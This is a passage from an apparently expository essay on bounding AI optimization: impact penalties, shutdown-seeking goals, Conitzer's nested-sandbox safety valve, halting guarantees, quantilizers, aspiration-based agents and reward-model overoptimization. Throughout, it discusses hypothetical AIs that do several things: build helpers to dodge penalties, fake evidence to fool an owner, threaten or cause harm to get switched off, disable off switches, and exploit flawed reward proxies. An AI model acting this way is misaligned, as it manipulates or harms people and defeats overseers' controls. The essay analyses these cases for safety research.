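The penalty covers only changes in what the agent itself could do, so the agent could avoid it by building a helper. Suppose the helper runs the laboratory, takes orders from nobody and leaves the workshop's wire and heating alone. The agent could still make about as many pins as before, so its "change" might stay at 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the plan scores 0.9949, higher than any plan in that column of the table. An agent can similarly escape an effort penalty by renting computers that the penalty doesn't count. Designers could count the helper's effort and abilities too,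 but they would need the definition of a helper that Armstrong struggled to find.

### An AI that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI a single final goal, its own shutdown. To get useful work out of it, people would put barriers between the AI and its off switch and remove them once it had done what they asked. For example, the paperclip agent's owner could keep the switch in a locked box and open the box after receiving ten paperclips. The agent would make the paperclips, press the switch and stop.

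The agent has no reason to keep checking its paperclips, because it values them only as a way to open the box. It can't recheck its shutdown either, because by then it is no longer running. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent can wrongly believe it has made paperclips, but perhaps can't wrongly believe it has shut down, because anything that is thinking can be certain it exists.

An agent might still try to disempower people before pressing the switch if it feared that a failed attempt to shut down would leave it no second chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block its attempt to disempower them, so pressing the switch straight away would be more reliable. They also note that people who noticed that attempt could let the agent shut down.

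The proxy problem now applies to the lock, because the agent cares about whatever opens the box. Nine paperclips and a convincing photograph work as well as ten paperclips if the photograph fools the owner. Goldstein and Robinson regard this kind of problem as a matter of designing the barriers well. They value the proposal partly because a badly designed barrier would lead to a shutdown and another attempt.

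Designers also have to specify what counts as shutdown. An AI that wants to shut down temporarily may set up defenses to stop anyone from disabling it permanently while it is off. One that wants to shut down as many times as possible would want to be switched on again, and one that values pressing the switch might disconnect it first so that it could keep pressing. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft worried that an AI seeking permanent shutdown might destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody could restart it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI that regards all its copies as itself could be dangerous, because it might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

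Another commenter pointed out that many current AI systems consist of many separate calls to a model, which may also create modified versions of itself, so it is unclear which of these would have to stop. Any versions that lack the shutdown goal will keep running. The draft's authors replied that for an agent with a continuous record of its experiences, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that record. This definition would cover the agent but not a modified version with its own record.

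Goldstein and Robinson don't think helpers are a serious problem. Like Salib, they expect an AI to worry that any helper it builds will learn the wrong goal, so they think it would choose a safe design, such as another shutdown-seeker. But as with the ten-paperclip agent, the helper only has to behave until its builder gets what it wants, in this case when the box opens.

### Causing trouble to get switched off

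The easiest way for a shutdown-seeking AI to reach its goal might be to make people want to turn it off. One commenter on the draft argued that for the difficult tasks people most want done, failing catastrophically is much easier than succeeding. The AI might also carry out a harmful act instead of only threatening it, if it could still threaten something worse.

The commenter compared two AIs. One threatens to blow up a building unless someone shuts it down, and the other demands $100 for a staples factory. The second AI has a reason not to make threats, because people can respond by switching it off, and then it gets no staples. The first AI lacks that reason, because the usual response to a threat, switching it off, achieves its goal. People also have more reason to give in to the first AI, since it can't make further demands once it is off.

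Another commenter suggested that people commit to shutting the AI down at the first plausible threat. This would reduce the harm from each threat, but it would also let the AI reach shutdown faster by making threats than by working. Goldstein and Robinson suggest changing the AI's surroundings so that it does better by completing the task than by misbehaving. For example, people could respond to a threat with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI enough computing power to keep running but not enough to manipulate anyone. Their draft also mentions two switches, one for a "happy" shutdown and one for a "sad" shutdown, with the sad one reserved for AIs that cause harm.

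These measures could work against an AI whose computing power people still control. But they depend on the AI learning that it gains nothing by causing trouble, and people may not find out that it hasn't learned this until it has caused some.

### A safety valve between two boxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the shutdown goal mainly as protection against an AI that turns out to be more capable than expected. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to help people. It therefore helps people if it is too weak to reach the switch, but shuts itself down if it is strong enough to be dangerous.

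Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the shutdown button lies between the two. If designers fear that the AI might gain unrestricted web access, they can create a public web page that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit. If they fear that it might learn to manipulate people, they can include puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating real people.

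Under this arrangement, an escape serves as a warning. The AI has a reason to trigger this tripwire, whereas it may want to avoid an ordinary one. But an AI strong enough to reach the switch could still make backup plans first, or create other AIs to confirm that the shutdown had worked. Conitzer therefore wants the AI to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, which brings back the problem of measuring impact.

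An AI might also delay its shutdown because of its training. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that was earlier instructed to complete all its objectives. It could put off shutting down until it had achieved the secondary goal as well as possible, perhaps by making large changes to the world. If the secondary goal were to make ten paperclips, the AI would return to the verification loop and delay shutdown until it was certain of the count.

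Developers could also defeat the valve. If an AI shut down instead of working, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until it held an AI that should have worried them. An AI could find a way to shut down only after years inside the sandbox, when society had come to depend on it. To make such a late shutdown less likely, Conitzer suggests escape puzzles that an AI would solve either immediately or never.

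Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody following this approach would ever create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

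Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents them to show how much could go wrong. The second assumption fails if abilities jump suddenly, and the last is a stopping rule for people.

### Programs that always end

An agent that stops only when its goals give it a reason to may keep going. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that must stop, whatever their goals. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Melo and colleagues conclude that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI always behaves as people want.

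But a designer doesn't have to deal with arbitrary programs. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always ends. A language model that writes one word after another might never finish, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly could still run forever, so Melo and colleagues would limit that outer loop too. A counter could force the agent into a final state after a certain number of steps, and no later input could take it out of that state.

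They also describe a version that works through the agent's goal:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t. After some time T, the cost must exceed any possible reward. One example is an exponential cost, αe^(βt). Suppose the largest reward is 1 and the cost after t hours is 0.001 × eᵗ. The cost passes 1 just before the seventh hour, but an agent that is only checking its paperclips would stop much earlier. Suppose it finished them after one hour and each check took another hour. The first check could add 0.009 to its reward at a cost of about 0.005. The second could add only 0.0009 at a cost of about 0.013, so the agent would halt after one check.

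A cost that always rises and eventually exceeds every reward isn't enough by itself to give an agent a reason to halt. The cost 2t / (1 + t) always rises and exceeds every reward after the first hour, but it rises by only about 0.0002 between hour 100 and hour 101. An agent that still hadn't made its paperclips, and had a 1% chance of finishing them in that hour, would gain by continuing, because halting wouldn't recover the cost it had already paid. The exponential cost avoids this because each hour adds more than the last. The agent would then have a reason to halt, but it would take a counter outside its control to make it halt.

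If a system is guaranteed to halt, it can in principle be checked by running it on every input. Checking every input of just 96 bits, about twelve characters of text, would take roughly 8 × 10²⁸ runs, or about 2.5 trillion years at a billion runs per second. Melo and colleagues accept that such checking may be impractical. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims to prove more generally that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time, even across all finite hardware.

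Melo and colleagues suggest having a second program, the judge, check each output as the system produces it and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This is much faster, but the judge has to detect harm, and they regard defining harm as the main practical difficulty. A judge might approve an agent's order for a ton of wire if it had no information about what the agent would do with it.

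Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't guarantee alignment. A program can do a great deal in a finite number of steps. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a manageable limit, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second but only two weeks on a supercomputer that performed 10¹⁸ per second. A much shorter program could email a factory, start a helper on another computer, and halt. They use the sorcerer's apprentice to show why a machine needs a guaranteed end, but a counter that stopped the broomstick after a thousand buckets would still let it flood the workshop if fifty were enough.

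## Choosing a good plan without choosing the best

A deadline or an impact penalty changes what an agent's score measures, but the agent still picks the plan with the highest score. If the penalty has a gap, a thorough search is likely to find it. Researchers working on mild optimization try to change how the agent picks. A mild optimizer with an order for ten paperclips would settle on a plan that is likely to work, without searching for tiny increases in its chance of success or tiny reductions in its measured impact. A small flaw in the impact measure would therefore do less damage.

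A threshold satisficer falls short of this aim because it accepts extreme plans along with modest ones and may build a maximizer. A better design would make extreme plans unlikely. Ideally, it would also have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent tries, which the agent could not easily bypass.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called the quantilizer in 2015. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. This might be how likely a person is to take that action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

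Suppose the base distribution describes how workers fill an order for ten paperclips. Half of them never count the paperclips, and one in 100,000 builds an inspection laboratory. The table shows how often a quantilizer takes each plan at different values of q. The figures are again invented.

| Plan | Chance of ten paperclips | Workers (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
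| Build a laboratory | 0.9999 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Recount and replace | 0.99 | 9.999% | 19.998% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Count once | 0.96 | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Don't count | 0.90 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When q is 0.1, the quantilizer nearly always recounts, and it builds the laboratory about once in 10,000 orders. A threshold satisficer with a level of 0.95 could build it every time. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the workers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to the plans workers sometimes use.

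### A limit on expected harm

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base probability and multiplies what is left by 1/q, so that it adds up to 1 again. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let C(a) be the harm that action a does, where C(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

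Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) C(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does at most ten times as much harm on average as the workers do, and one that picks from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times as much. The designer doesn't need to know what C measures, so the limit covers kinds of harm nobody anticipated.

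Suppose one base action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01. The chance of a catastrophe is then at most 1 in 10,000 for each decision. It reaches that level only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. If catastrophic actions are equally common at every rank, the chance stays at one in a million. A designer can't assume they are equally common, since an action such as seizing a factory may rank high because it makes ten paperclips very likely.

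If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with the maximum 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Workers who made the same 10,000 decisions in their usual way would have about a 1% chance. To bring the quantilizer's chance down to 1%, the designer would need a base distribution in which only one action in a hundred million is catastrophic.

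Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee to a designer who knows only that the base distribution does little harm on average. The forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this the important part of her work. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the harm may come from that action. *When to use quantilization*, another forum post, applies this argument to agents that maximize utility minus a penalty for taking unusual actions. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action. If the base distribution contains a million equally common actions, always taking one of them makes it a million times as likely, which multiplies any hidden harm in it by a million.

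### When the hidden part can also be good

The guarantee assumes that whatever the designer left out of the utility function can make an action much worse than it looks, but not much better. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines what happens without that assumption. He divides the value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't.

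If the implicit reward is never positive, and the base distribution loses at most k of it on average, a quantilizer is guaranteed an average value of at least

(average explicit reward under Q) − k / q

A smaller q raises the first term but worsens the second. In the workshop, suppose k is 0.001, measured in the same units as the chance of ten paperclips. Imitating the workers then guarantees about 0.932. Setting q to 0.1 raises the guarantee to 0.980, but setting it to 0.01 reduces the guarantee to 0.890 because the possible hidden loss grows to 0.1. If k is 0.1, no quantilizer does better than simple imitation, which guarantees 0.833.

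Suppose the implicit reward can be very large in either direction. The base distribution contains two equally common actions, one with a hidden benefit of a million and the other with a hidden harm of a million, so the average hidden effect is zero. But if the harmful action has the higher explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time. Carey shows that in this setting imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

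The task determines which case applies. *When to use quantilization* suggests that an agent with a fully general, autonomous task belongs in the two-sided case, since its actions could have complex effects far into the future. The one-sided assumption may be reasonable for a narrower task if a modest improvement on human performance is enough and people have put everything important into either the utility function or their own behavior. The post leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

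### Unreliable bases, long sequences and hard tasks

The limit is only as reliable as the base distribution. Suppose workers take a catastrophic action one time in a million, but a program trained to predict them estimates the rate at one in a thousand. With q at 0.01, the limit on the probability of catastrophe rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. People may also be safe for reasons that don't carry over to a machine. A worker who orders a ton of wire by mistake probably gets a phone call from the supplier before anything happens, while an agent that places orders through a website may not.

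The base distribution also limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer to do its job. MIRI points out that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If one worker in a million would hand the order to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000 decisions, however well the maximizer would perform, while a threshold satisficer has no such limit. But if the workers routinely pass their problems to powerful optimizing software, the quantilizer may often do so too.

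Long sequences of decisions cause trouble even if no single action is dangerous. Suppose that on any given day one trader in a hundred sells a certain share, and that the market crashes only if the same trader sells ten days in a row. A trader who follows this base distribution independently each day has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of doing so. If selling ranks in the top 1% every day, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 sells on all ten days. Each day it makes selling 100 times as likely, which is within its limit, but over ten days these factors multiply to 10²⁰ and make the sequence certain. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

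A designer could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead of single steps. The factor of 100 would then apply to all ten days together. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they have to cover, so an agent can't list and rank them all. People also have far less evidence about how often a long plan occurs than about how often a single action does.

When a task requires a plan that people almost never produce, a quantilizer can be useful or safe, but not both. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses quantilizers that draw their actions from a model that imitates people. If such a quantilizer draws only once, it is no more capable than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Suppose one base plan in a billion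 would cure a disease. To find such a plan reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is one in a million divided by q, or about 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The designer can improve the base distribution instead, for instance by asking the model to write as an unusually capable person would. That makes good plans more common without lowering q. But nobody can observe how often an imaginary person of superhuman ability does something catastrophic, so the designer has less reason to trust the result.

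### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In another, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. He took several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations of each task, ranked them by the proxy, and trained the quantilizers to imitate the top fraction.

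In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the proxy and did worse on the true goal than the quantilizers. Only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly improved on plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and in the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that the theorem doesn't strictly cover a trained network, because the network only approximates a quantilizer. The tests support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

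Later work on language models has used a method close to quantilizing, called best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a second program scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as a simple method that is almost as good as a quantilizer. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so best-of-N makes it at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, just as a quantilizer makes an action at most 1/q times as likely.

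*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic way to choose answers, because best-of-N sampling can pick ones that exploit errors in the scoring program. It also shows that, in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations over an average answer, or about 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore raises the possible gain by less than half, while making the limit on harm a hundred times looser.

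*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) builds a similar ranking into training. An answer's reward is the share of a reference model's answers that score lower. A parameter β sets how far the trained model may move from the reference model. When β is 0.01, training raises the probability of only about the top 5% of answers, and when β is 0.001, only about the top 1%.

At its theoretical optimum, this kind of training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward R by e^(R/β), then divides by the average of those factors. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is β(e^(1/β) − 1), so the best answer becomes about 1/β times as likely. A β of 0.01 therefore gives the same limit of 100 as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But a real model may not reach the optimum, and the method is meant to improve answers, not to test whether the limit prevents rare disasters. In a discussion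 published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Aiming for an average

A quantilizer still prefers more utility to less, but its base distribution restrains it. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project want an agent that pursues an aspiration, a value or interval it tries to hit in expectation, instead of maximizing a measure of the world. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that works with any number of measures. It is easiest to follow with one, such as the number of paperclips the agent makes.

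The agent needs a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. The task has to end after a limited number of steps, and no situation may occur twice. Before it starts, the agent works backward from the end to find the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve from every situation, and after every action. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate action freely.
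2. Give the action its own aspiration, by moving the current aspiration the shortest distance that brings it within the action's range.
3. If the action's aspiration is too high or too low, pick a second action that errs in the other direction.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average match the current aspiration.
5. Take the action, see what situation results, and set a new aspiration for it.

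Suppose the agent's aspiration is an average of 10 paperclips and it can use one of two machines. Machine A leads to an average of between 14 and 22 paperclips and machine B to between 0 and 6, depending on how the agent continues. The closest averages to 10 are 14 for A and 6 for B. If p is the probability of using A, the agent needs 14p + 6(1 − p) = 10, so p = ½ and it tosses a coin to choose the machine. If some other action could produce an average of exactly 10, the agent could take it without tossing a coin.

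Now suppose the coin picks machine A, which draws good or poor wire with equal probability. With good wire the agent can reach any average from 16 to 28, and with poor wire any average from 12 to 16. The aspiration of 14 is at the bottom of A's range, so the agent takes the bottom of the new range, 16 with good wire or 12 with poor. These average to 14, as the agent planned. An aspiration of 16, a quarter of the way up A's range, would become 19 or 13. If the machine has made five paperclips by then, the agent subtracts them and aims for the rest.

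Each step preserves the average, so the expected total is 10 if the agent's model is accurate and 10 was achievable at the start. The same method works for an interval. An aspiration of 9 to 11 becomes 14 to 16 for machine A and 4 to 6 for machine B, and a coin toss between them again averages 9 to 11. If the interval is too wide for the next range, the agent narrows it to fit.

### Certainty and gambles

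This agent has no reason to enter a verification loop, because it meets its aspiration once it expects an average of 10 paperclips. A recount alone wouldn't change that average, and making spares would raise it above the target. The aspiration still permits a recount.

The same holds if the measure is the chance of success. Suppose the agent aims for a chance of between 0.95 and 0.97 of making exactly ten paperclips. Making ten and counting them once gives a chance of 0.96, which is within the range. Building the laboratory gives 0.9999, which is too high. But the agent can build the laboratory 96% of the time and do nothing the other 4%, for an average chance of about 0.96. An upper limit on the average therefore prevents the agent from always choosing the extreme plan, but still lets it choose that plan most of the time.

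Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, which accepts a plan if its expected utility lies between two limits, has the same loophole. The aspiration-based agent starts out as an ordinary threshold satisficer if the upper end of its interval is the highest average it could reach. Dima and colleagues point out that it may not remain one, because the interval can narrow as the agent acts and end up below that maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

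A plan can also meet its target on average and still be a gamble. A plan with an even chance of 20 paperclips or none averages 10 but never produces 10. The agent in the two-machine example takes a less extreme gamble, but it may still end up well above or below its target. One remedy is to prefer plans whose results vary less. A simple version favors actions whose own aspiration is close to the current one, and a more thorough version calculates the variance of the final total. The variance is 100 for an even gamble between 20 and 0, 16 for one between 14 and 6, and zero for a certain 10. The agent should not try to make the variance as small as possible, though, because each further recount or repair could reduce it a little more.

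The designer can also set several aspirations at once. Dima and colleagues show how to require a minimum probability of desirable events and a maximum probability of undesirable ones. The paperclip agent might need at least a 0.95 probability of making ten paperclips and at most a 0.001 probability of flooding the workshop. This limits the risk of floods more directly than an average would, but it only works for harms that somebody has listed and that the agent's model can predict.

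### Using the freedom that remains

A maximizer usually has only one best plan, or a few equally good ones. But many plans can produce an average of 10, and the agent picks its candidate actions freely, so the designer can add other criteria and still meet the target. Dima and colleagues suggest several such criteria.

One of these is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down. It is defined as the highest Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that the agent could give to the future course of events. An agent that gains control of ten machines, each of which can be on or off, can set them in 1,024 combinations and so can add as much as ten bits of entropy. An agent that seized a factory to make ten paperclips would meet its aspiration but do badly on this criterion.

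The measure is rough because it counts possibilities without regard to their importance. A pack of cards can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so if the agent's model tracks the cards, the ability to shuffle them adds about 226 bits, while the ability to cut off a hospital's electricity adds one bit.

Another criterion favors actions that resemble a default way of behaving, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar work. The default serves the same purpose as a quantilizer's base distribution and requires the same trust.

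Dima and colleagues advise against picking the action with the best safety score, since the agent would then be maximizing a new proxy. They suggest choosing at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. An action with a total safety penalty of g gets a probability proportional to e^(−βg), where β sets how much the penalty matters. If two actions have penalties of 1 and 3, the agent picks the safer one 55% of the time when β is 0.1, 88% of the time when β is 1, and almost always when β is 5. Dima and colleagues add that randomness can itself protect against harm, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Turner and Tadepalli's result weakens this argument if the agent picks distant outcomes at random instead of single actions.

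An agent that looks only one step ahead can work faster than it needs to, even when it follows a rule meant to avoid extremes. Suppose it can make or unbend up to six paperclips a day and has four days to end up with ten. One plausible rule is to stay as near as possible to the middle of what can still happen. The agent then makes six on the first day and four on the second, because having nothing left to do is the middle position. Another plausible rule is to change as little as possible each day. The agent then does nothing for two days, makes four on the third, and has to make six on the last. Under either rule it works at full speed on one day, although two or three paperclips a day would have been enough. A criterion that takes the later days into account can avoid this, but it requires more calculation.

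Most of the safety comes from these additional criteria. The aspiration removes the agent's reason to make more paperclips or to become more certain of them, but a takeover that produces ten on average would still satisfy it. So would building a helper that maximizes something, as long as the average is still ten. Whether the agent avoids such plans depends on the penalties, on β and on what its model of the world includes.

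The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm hits its target and that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the environment. Their numerical experiments on small random environments measured how quickly one part of the method works, not how safely the agent behaves. They also report preliminary signs that an agent with a single measure could learn the ranges it needs by trial and error.

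### Goals with a right amount

Homeostatic goals rest on a similar idea. A body regulates its temperature and blood sugar around a set point and suffers if either is too high or too low. A designer can give an agent a goal of this shape by penalizing it for its distance from the target in both directions. If n is the number of paperclips, one such utility function is

U = −(n − 10)²

Under this goal, nine or eleven paperclips score −1 and a thousand score −980,100, whereas a goal that gives 1 for exactly ten and 0 for everything else would score all three the same. An agent that accidentally makes an eleventh paperclip therefore has little to gain from drastic measures to remove it.

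A squared penalty also helps when an agent has several goals. Suppose its targets are ten paperclips and ten pins, with a squared penalty for missing each. If it is five pins short, the next pin improves its score by 25 − 16 = 9. If it is one paperclip short, the last paperclip improves its score by only 1. So the agent works first on whichever target it is furthest from, and no surplus of paperclips can make up for missing pins. If its score were the total number of paperclips and pins, it could do well by making many of one and none of the other.

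For an agent that maximizes this utility, the average works out as

E[U] = −(E[n] − 10)² − Var(n)

The first term penalizes an average that differs from 10, as an aspiration of 10 would. The second penalizes uncertainty about the result, so the agent rejects the even gamble between 20 and 0, which scores −100. But the agent also gains from every check and repair that reduces the variance, even slightly, which brings back the verification loop. A designer who wants the agent to tolerate some uncertainty has to limit the maximizing as well, for example by asking for an expected utility between −0.05 and −0.01 instead of the highest possible.

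A homeostatic goal usually has to hold over time, too. A thermostat keeps running after the room reaches 20 degrees, and an agent that has to keep ten paperclips on a table must keep monitoring them. Engineers often give a thermostat a range, say from 19 to 21 degrees, within which it does nothing. Similarly, the paperclip agent could face no penalty for anything between nine and eleven. It would then ignore one missing paperclip, but if it maximizes, it still has a reason to guard against losing two.

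## Stopping the training process before the proxy fails

Caps, thresholds and aspirations limit the agent that training produces. But training is also an optimizer, and developers can stop it at any point. Stopping early makes sense if optimizing an imperfect score first improves the results people want and then makes them worse. Researchers have measured this effect in language models and small simulated worlds, and have proposed rules for when to stop.

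### A curve that rises and then falls

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, and it can be wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

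To find out when a proxy fails, researchers need to know how good each answer is, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the gold model's comparisons between answers. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

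They measured how far the optimization had moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, P(x) is the optimized model's probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimized model favors answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

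gold reward = d(a − bd)

The starting model's average reward is set to zero. The number a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly its curve bends down later. The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
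| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sampling about 147 answers works best. With 24 million, the selected answer is on average no better than the model's first answer, although its proxy score is far higher.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. Reinforcement learning is also easier to take too far, because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, while a best-of-n sampler needs many times more answers for each unit of d than for the last.

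Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The problem also occurs in methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

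Many developers lower the reward during training to penalize KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, a model trained with the penalty got no higher gold reward than one trained without it, though the result may depend on the training settings.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond a certain length. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline, because if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly but never fall.

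Suppose a model proposes plans for making ten paperclips, and a proxy that relies on a camera ranks them. The top 5% of plans consist of holding up a photograph of ten paperclips, and are worth nothing. For the rest, a plan's true value equals its rank, from 0 for the worst plan to 0.95 for the best honest one. The average true value of the best of n plans is then

n / (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

A single random plan has an average value of 0.45. Picking the plan the proxy ranks highest gives an average of 0.62 from four plans but only 0.07 from fifty, because fifty plans almost always include a photograph. Sampling four plans gives the best result, even though the proxy ranks 95% of plans correctly.

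Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions, which best-of-n sampling meets, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, it has a single peak. Their method, HedgeTune, locates this peak using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the answers at random but favors those with higher scores.

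To test the softer version, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy misleading for the highest-scoring ones. Even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5%, the tuned method got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained proxies on simulated human preferences and applied them to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. They could find a good stopping point when the true reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

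A pass-or-fail test can impose a similar limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct and all of those pass, but 10% of the wrong ones pass too. Of every 100 programs, 37 pass and 30 of those are correct, so a program that passes has an 81% chance of being correct, however many attempts came before it. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program that passes does harm, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a related finding that, as the number of samples grows, reward models' success at picking a correct answer levels off well below the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

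Selecting more cautiously can be an alternative to sampling less. In tests on a set of math problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* found that as the number of samples grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while its pessimistic method kept improving.

### A rule based on the proxy's error

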